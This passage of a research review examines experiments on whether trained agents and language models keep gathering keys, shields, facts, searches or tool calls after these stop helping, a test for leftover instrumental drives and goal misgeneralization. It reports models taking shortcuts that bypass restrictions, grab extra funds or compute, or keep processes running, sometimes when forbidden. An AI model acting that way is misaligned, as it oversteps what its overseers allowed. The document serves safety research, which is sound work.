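Neither experiment varied how much the agent loses by gathering. The agent loses time in one and apples in the other, and both losses depend on the layout. An experimenter could add a penalty for each key or shield gathered, but an agent with no input for the penalty could anticipate it only from a visible sign that had the same meaning in training. A goal-conditioned agent could receive the penalty as part of its goal, which is one reason to run the test on such an agent.

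### Following a partner at a loss

Another of Shah and colleagues' examples involves a larger and more obvious loss. An agent in a 3D world has to visit five coloured locations in an order it does not know. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the locations in the correct order, then dropped out partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route, so it did not have to find the order by trial and error.

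At test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong location. The agent kept following the new partner and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which gave it the information to detect that following was a mistake. Other researchers had built this agent for a different purpose, unlike the agents in Keys and Chests and Monster Gridworld, which came from experiments designed to produce the failure.

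The agent had learned to follow its partner as a means to an end and kept following when this became harmful, although following is not the same as gathering. This behavior fits a habit better than a weak drive to follow, which would have given way as the losses mounted. A failure to learn that partners can be wrong also fits better, since the training partner was never wrong. The agent was also trained separately to predict the partner's position, which may have made the network more sensitive to the partner. Shah and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty, so their results don't show how large a loss would have made the agent stop.

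### More varied training as a remedy

The agents trained on 100 steps in Monster Gridworld show that frequent use of a resource need not lead to excessive gathering. They too needed shields at the start of almost every episode. Unlike the other agents, they also trained through periods without monsters, when collecting shields wasted time, so they learned to collect shields when monsters were a threat and stop when the threat was gone, as expected of a shared competence.

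This result doesn't show whether the agents trained on 25 steps had a drive or a poorly learned condition, because training with useless shields would correct either one. Shah and colleagues also trained the two groups separately from scratch, so the result shows that more varied training prevents the excess, but it doesn't show that further training removes it once it exists. An experimenter could test removal by continuing to train the 25-step networks on longer episodes.

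The remedy may also be narrow, because the agents trained on 100 steps could have learned only that shields are useless when no monsters are visible. An experimenter could test this by keeping the monsters visible but locked behind a wall, provided the agent has learned elsewhere that monsters can't pass through walls. If the agent collects extra shields again, it has learned to respond to an empty grid rather than to whether shields are useful.

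How much training variety is enough depends on the task. In the replication of Keys and Chests, agents collected too many keys until the share of training levels with plentiful keys reached about 10%. The same researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

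The higher threshold for keys makes sense, because collecting surplus keys usually delays the reward, while going to the wrong object can lose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves in general terms that when corrections are rare, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses so little reward on average that training may stop without correcting it.

The researchers' remedy is to choose training levels by the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's actual return. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in levels with plentiful keys, so it practises on those levels more often. The method also creates similar levels by making small changes to them. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, the most flexible version of the method worked in all three of their games, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels in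 the original supply exposed the wrong goal.

The best possible return can rarely be calculated exactly outside small grids. When the researchers instead estimated it from the highest return that an agent had achieved in that level, the same method did worse at Keys and Chests than training on randomly chosen levels. If an agent has never done well in a level with few chests, this estimate is too low, so the agent's regret looks small and it gets too little training on that level. The method could therefore fail to detect that an agent always collects too many keys.

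Agents trained only on levels with plentiful keys did well on such levels but not when keys were scarce. An experimenter who tested them only with surplus keys might think they had learned to use keys sensibly. Any test of a remedy therefore needs to check that the agent still gathers when gathering helps.

All these remedies require a person or program to identify which situations to include. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, because training always leaves many features of the world unchanged. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also mentions a 2023 study by Starace that trained goal-conditioned agents with written task descriptions to encourage them to learn the intended goal. That study is closer to the full test in that the agent receives its goal as an input, but it aimed to prevent goal misgeneralization and did not test agents with a useless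 resource.

### Old goals after new training

Training an agent on another goal may not be enough to change what it has already learned to value. In their maze experiments, Brown and Young gave most of the agents a second stage of training, with a different object as the goal. Each stage lasted three million steps. They then tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

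The agents tended to go for objects that shared a colour or shape with their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. When both goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the two training stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. These results make it plausible that a value learned early in training could remain after the agent is no longer trained on the original goal.

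However, the agents had learned to pursue these objects as ends rather than means. The old object also did not appear during the second stage in this part of the study, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value it. In contrast, the agents trained on longer episodes in Monster Gridworld encountered useless shields and wasted time by collecting them. The two experiments suggest that an agent should train with the useless resource present, because training it on goals that merely don't involve the resource may leave an old attraction intact.

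An experimenter could test this for means by training an agent on goals behind a locked door, then on nearby goals in a room without keys, and finally placing a key in that room. A comparison group would have useless keys in the room throughout the second stage. If the first group fetches more useless keys than the comparison group, practice with useless keys reduced the attraction. A longer keyless second stage would show whether the attraction fades with time alone.

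### Exploring when the information can't be used

Exploration has received less attention than keys and shields. The closest study is Rentschler and Roberts's *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025). They used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one from its recent experience. They gave the agents no bonus for exploring, to find out when the agents would explore anyway because the information might earn them more reward later.

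In one task, the agent chose between three slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. In the other, Frozen Lake, it had to find a goal on a grid without falling into holes, and earned more for reaching the goal quickly. Each task stayed the same for a block of episodes, then changed at random. Rentschler and Roberts trained the network, a small language model called Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards.

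They varied the average length of a block. When the task changes after every episode, nothing the agent learns about one task can help with the next. The table gives the agents' rewards on a scale where 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the result for an agent that knows the best actions:

| Average episodes per block | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
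| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The reward also depended on how much the agent could remember. On the slot machines, reducing the record from 1,024 tokens to 32 lowered the reward from 0.70 to −0.05. On Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, limiting the record to 256 tokens was enough to lower the reward from 0.67 to 0.12. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when tasks don't recur or the agent can't remember them.

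But the main measure was reward, which is a poor guide to whether an agent is exploring for no reason. The slot machines are new every episode, so the agent can't identify the best one and should score about 0 whether it tries them all or always picks the first. An agent with a strong drive to explore would therefore get about the same score in the bottom row as an agent with none. To distinguish them, the experimenter would have to count how often the agent tries something new and deduct a known amount of reward each time.

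In one experiment, Rentschler and Roberts measured the variety of actions directly. They trained agents to maximize reward only within the current episode, so the training objective did not reward gathering information for later episodes. On the slot machines, these agents still began by trying different machines, and their choices varied less as they gained experience. Their rewards were about as high as those of agents trained to plan ahead. On Frozen Lake they did worse than those agents, scoring 0.41 against 0.67, but still far better than chance.

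Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network behaves roughly like Thompson sampling, a method that picks an action according to how likely it is to be the best. This explains the early variety and its later decline better than a drive to explore does, because such an agent tries many actions when it is uncertain and fewer as evidence builds up, without placing any value on information. The decline also counts against a fixed attraction to variety. Early variety alone is therefore weak evidence of a drive, even in an agent whose training gave no reward for exploring.

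A direct test could give an agent trained on long blocks a record that already identifies the best machine. For example, the record could contain enough plays of the three machines to show that they pay out 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Each further try of the middle machine would then lose 0.4 of a payout on average compared with the best machine, and each try of the worst would lose 0.8. An agent that has learned to explore only for information should stay with the best machine. An agent that explores for its own sake should sometimes try the others, and should choose the middle one more often than the worst if the size of the loss affects its choices.

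The experimenter would also have to make clear to the agent that the machines won't change. In the original study, a block with an average length of 30 episodes had a one-in-thirty chance of ending after each episode, and the agent wasn't told when a new block began. Trying another machine now and then could therefore be a sensible way to check whether the task had changed.

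## Results from language-model agents

A language model receives its goal as text, so an experimenter can make a resource useless by editing a sentence or a file. The model's training is harder to control. Outsiders rarely know what tasks a commercial model was trained on, so when they see it gathering something useless, they can't tell whether training rewarded gathering. Most of the studies below therefore use models that are already trained and test only whether a behaviour stops when it no longer helps.

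### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, small mazes drawn in text. The model saw the whole maze and chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its moves that did not follow a shortest route, 75% went towards the key.

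In the maze with a useless key on one of two equally short routes, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence of attraction than it looks. Only 2.8% of moves in the doorless maze were wrong, or about one every four runs if a run took ten moves. The success rate suggests that only one run failed. Runs ended after 30 moves, so a model that walked back and forth near the key could have made 15 wrong moves in that run, perhaps half of the total. The figure also lacks a chance baseline. If the only wrong turning in a maze leads to the key, every wrong turn goes towards it, whatever the cause.

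The model picked up the key automatically by entering its square, so the 17% includes any accidental visits. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 11% and 26%. For the maze with two routes, neither the main table nor the appendix gives how often the model crossed the key's square when it was empty. The key raised the log-odds of taking that route by 0.72 if the model crossed the empty square in 50% of runs, but by only 0.10 if it did so in 65%.

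Arghal and colleagues report that, on average, the squares the model visited both with and without the key made up 66% of those it visited in either run. But the model chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs in an identical maze would also differ, and they don't report the overlap for such a pair. The lower success rate with the key is also weak evidence. The percentages fit 49 or 98 pairs of runs, although the text mentions 100, and with either number a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

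The model might favour one direction. When the researchers mirrored and rotated ordinary mazes, its success and accuracy did not change significantly, but their accuracy measure counts every shortest route as correct, so it can't detect a preference among equally short routes. Some wrong moves may also come from misreading the maze. The researchers reconstructed the model's representation of ordinary mazes from its internal activity, and on average 58% of its wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. They did not report this figure for the mazes with keys.

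The instructions may have encouraged the model to fetch the key. Even in mazes without a door, they described how keys open doors, stressed that the model had to get the key first, and included an example with both objects. They also required the fewest possible steps, so a detour went against the goal. But the researchers had limited the model to brief reasoning, because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning about large mazes. It may therefore have processed the instructions superficially and treated fetching the key as part of the task.

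Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This explains the results as well as a drive does. Both explanations predict that the model will often take a key when it requires no detour, and less often when it does. The association also requires fewer assumptions about training, because the model need never have been rewarded for fetching a key. Researchers could test this by giving the door-opening object an invented name, such as "dax". If the model ignored a useless dax but still fetched useless keys, the familiar word would account for the difference.

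### A permitted shortcut that stops helping

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) kept the task the same and changed whether a shortcut helped with it. The researchers gave ten models seven computing tasks that an office assistant might do, each with an official way to finish and a shortcut. They ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for 210 runs per version. Policy permitted the shortcut in two of the versions, but it helped in only one. The models used it 7.6 percentage points less often in the version where it did not help.

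The paper gives most results as differences, so some of the counts here are calculated from them. When the shortcut was useful but forbidden, the models used it in 4 of 210 runs. Permitting it raised the rate by 6.2 points, to 8.1% (17 runs). Making it useless then lowered the rate by 7.6 points, to about 0.5% (1 run).

The total supports this figure. The paper counts 86 cases across the eight versions, and the reported counts and differences imply that seven of them account for 80. That would leave 6 cases for the version in which someone was monitoring the agent, close to the 4 without monitoring.

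If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the remaining rate would be about 0.1% to 2.6%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the runs come from only ten models and two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases. If the single remaining case came from one of those two, their combined rate would be 1 in 42, and the interval would extend up to 12%.

A shared competence explains these results better than a drive does. If the models had taken such shortcuts for no reason in even 5% of runs, there would have been about ten cases, but there was only one. Policy permitted the useless shortcut, so obedience to a rule doesn't explain why the models didn't take it. The one case may have been a mistake about whether the shortcut was useful. A later audit of the logs classed it, like nearly all the other shortcuts taken, as an attempt to complete the task.

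The experiment covers only part of what a test for leftover drives needs. Some of the shortcuts obtained extra funds or computing time, while others kept a process running, bypassed a restriction or saved information for later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that some of these shortcuts are not standard examples of instrumental convergence. The one remaining case is too few to show whether resource gathering persists more than the other behaviours. The models also ignored the permitted shortcut in 92% of runs when it was useful, so the experiment had little behaviour to remove.

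### Asking when nothing is missing

Shah and colleagues reported an early example of useless information gathering in their 2022 work on goal misgeneralization. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both before answering. With one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right questions. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", waited for the user to answer "6", then gave the correct result.

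The researchers ran 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, but they show the rates only in a graph. They describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. A simpler explanation is that none of the examples began with an answer, much as the agents in Monster Gridworld had hardly ever seen a grid without monsters. Gopher asked as many questions as there were unknowns, except when there were none. It also lost nothing by asking, so the result doesn't show how much it would give up to ask a question.

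Current models still ask for information they have already been given. *EA-Bench* (2026) compares the number of facts an agent requests with the smallest number it needs. In one task, the model Astra asked whether anyone had confirmed and applied a credit against a bill, although the file showed that the credit was in effect. Kimi K3 asked for a delivery address that was in its file. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens, and checking a payment or an address before acting on it can be a sensible precaution.

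*PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports on the questions agents ask when operating a computer on someone's behalf. Of 609 questions asked across all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. On information-seeking tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases.

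Many of the redundant questions may be requests for approval. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked something in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. In the first group, they usually asked the user to confirm the action. The difference looks more like a response to the user's wishes than a fixed urge to ask. The questions unrelated to any requirement are harder to explain this way.

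Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, matched useful facts with useless ones. Their agents had to plan deliveries, staff rotas and similar operations with out-of-date records, and could question an operator who knew the current facts. The researchers calculated the value of each fact as

value = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for one that can't be carried out. Learning a fact has zero value when the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be. In one task, a higher price for glucose syrup cuts a sweet maker's profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so learning the price doesn't improve the decision. For many useful facts, the researchers wrote a "twin", a similar fact about another object with a value of zero. For example, one vehicle's early return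 time might change the best routes, while another's might not.

Only GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked questions regularly. Before submitting a first plan, these three models learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. The preference for useful facts disappeared on most of the largest tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the useful facts despite asking about 11 questions per task.

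These models seem to have trouble telling which facts matter. Besides asking unnecessary questions, they failed to ask some necessary ones, and their first plans were often impossible to carry out because they had missed something important. Asking about a twin may even be reasonable, since an agent that asks when a vehicle must return doesn't know beforehand whether the answer will change its plan. The researchers calculate the value of asking from the true answer alone, so a twin is not a strict test of useless exploration.

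### Searching a source that has failed

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language-model agents with a worthless search tool. Each agent had eight actions to search for facts and answer a question. In the main failure condition, every search returned an unrelated paragraph. On a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the agent to judge the latest result, and the agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until their actions ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer on only one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

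An agent could not be sure that the next search would fail too, because in other conditions the source recovered after one, two or three failures, and nobody told the agent which condition it was in. But expecting the source to recover doesn't explain all the searching, since Llama-3.1-8B answered straight away at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured doing so.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects, which is hard to reconcile with a steady drive to search. When told it could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the source would have recovered after three failures. Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failed source when its reasoning mode was on, compared with 11% when it was off. When smaller models were told their budget, they tended to answer on the last action allowed, and raising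 the budget from eight actions to sixteen moved their answers to the sixteenth. A routine of searching until something interrupts it would explain these results better. However, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found more needless searches in reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't always reduce searching.

Zhang and colleagues also stated a price of 0.05 per call, against 1 for a correct answer. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. They may have had a drive worth more than 0.05 per search, or they may have ignored the price, and testing a single price can't distinguish between these explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5, in contrast, answered almost every question, regardless of the evidence. However, its instructions now also stated the budget and warned that a missing answer counted as wrong. The researchers never gave Haiku these additions without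 the price, so the price may not have caused the change in its behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 5 did better. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had started failing at the third result. It still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where a rule of answering after five useless results would have made it answer.

Search-R1 comes closest to the full test, because other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search tool. When the source failed, it searched to the end of its budget on 45% of questions and answered from memory after one or two searches on 27%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the network from before that training, so their results don't show whether the training caused the extra searches. Search-R1 also labeled 89% of real results useless, so it may not have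 detected any change.

Training can teach a model when to stop buying information. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task with 14 options that a model could pay to inspect. Before training, the model found an option worth about 93 within the first few inspections, then inspected all the others in case one was better. It spent 134 and finished at −41. After training, it found the same option, stopped after eight inspections costing 27, and finished with 66. This pair was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often either version overspent. The untrained model gave a reason for continuing, which suggests it misjudged the value of more information rather than gathering it for its own sake.

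### Tool calls on easy problems

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) counted how often each model called a code interpreter on school-level maths problems that it solved without tools in at least four of eight attempts. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 0.44 and Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86. ReTool-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, made 3.09.

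Some of these calls may have helped, since Haiku was right on only 71% of its "easy" attempts without tools and 73% with them. On these problems, access to the tool lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99% to 95% and Gemini's from 98% to 86%.

The researchers also followed models through training that rewarded only correct answers. On hard competition problems, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. The reward didn't penalize calls, so a call was worth making if it raised the chance of a correct answer even slightly. The results on school-level problems are better evidence about a leftover drive, but they are mixed. Calls per problem rose from 1.5 to 2.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 1.0 to 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

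Zeng and colleagues then continued the training but deducted 0.05 for each call in a correct solution. The smaller model's calls fell to 0.3 on school-level problems, where its accuracy stayed at 92%, but it still made about 2.4 on competition problems. It had kept the skill but largely stopped using it where it did not help. However, this result comes from training with a penalty, not from giving a trained model a new goal.

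The researchers think that models call tools partly because they underrate their own knowledge. To test this, they trained ReTool-32B to prefer solutions with few calls. Its calls fell by 83% and its accuracy rose by three points. But this training would reduce needless calls whatever their cause, including a drive or a habit.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models have better information about when they need a tool than their behaviour suggests. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. The researchers trained a probe to detect, before a model began its reply, whether the task required a tool. Given one task that required a tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly about 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. As with the robot policies that kept reaching for the wrong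 object, the models contained the relevant information, but it did not control their behaviour.

Sun and colleagues also told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. The Qwen models cut useful calls along with useless ones. For Qwen3-4B, cutting a call on a hard task lowered accuracy about 2.5 times as much as cutting one on an easy task. Llama-3.3-70B cut its calls with almost no loss of accuracy. An experimenter who makes tool use expensive in a test therefore needs to check that the model still uses the tool when the benefit justifies the expense. Neither study of tool calls covers the models released in the second half of 2026.

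### Comparing what was useless and what it cost

The table covers the studies that set up a useless behaviour or counted one against a reference.

| Study | What was useless | Cost of doing it | Comparison or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | A key with no door to open | Extra steps, or none with two equal routes | Same maze without a key, but no rate for the empty square |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | A permitted shortcut | No stated penalty | Same tasks with a useful shortcut |
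| Shah and colleagues | A question about a known number | None | Expressions with one to three unknowns |
| *EA-Bench* | Requests for facts in the task file | Counts as an unneeded request | Smallest number of facts needed |
| Tang and colleagues | Facts that leave the best plan unchanged | Uses up one of 15 replies | Similar facts that change the plan |
| Zhang and colleagues | Searches of a failed source | Uses up actions; 0.05 per call in one condition | Judgments, beliefs, permission, budget and a backup tool |
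| *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* | Further inspections of options | A known price | Same task before and after training |
| Zeng and colleagues | Tool calls on problems the model can solve | None at test | Accuracy without tools; training with and without a price |
| Sun and colleagues | Tool calls on easy tasks | A warning that tools are expensive | Harder versions of the tasks; internal probes |

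None of these studies raised the penalty for taking a resource in steps to find the point at which a model became indifferent. Decoys, which are never-useful objects matched with formerly useful ones, are also rare. Tang and colleagues' twins come closest, but they match a useless fact with a useful one.

A matched condition without the resource is especially important for language models, because a tool can change their behavior even when they don't use it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on the same questions with and without a related tool that none of the questions required. With the tool available, the share of questions the models answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. An experimenter who measured only the loss in performance would wrongly attribute it to needless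 tool use, when most of the failures involved no tool call.
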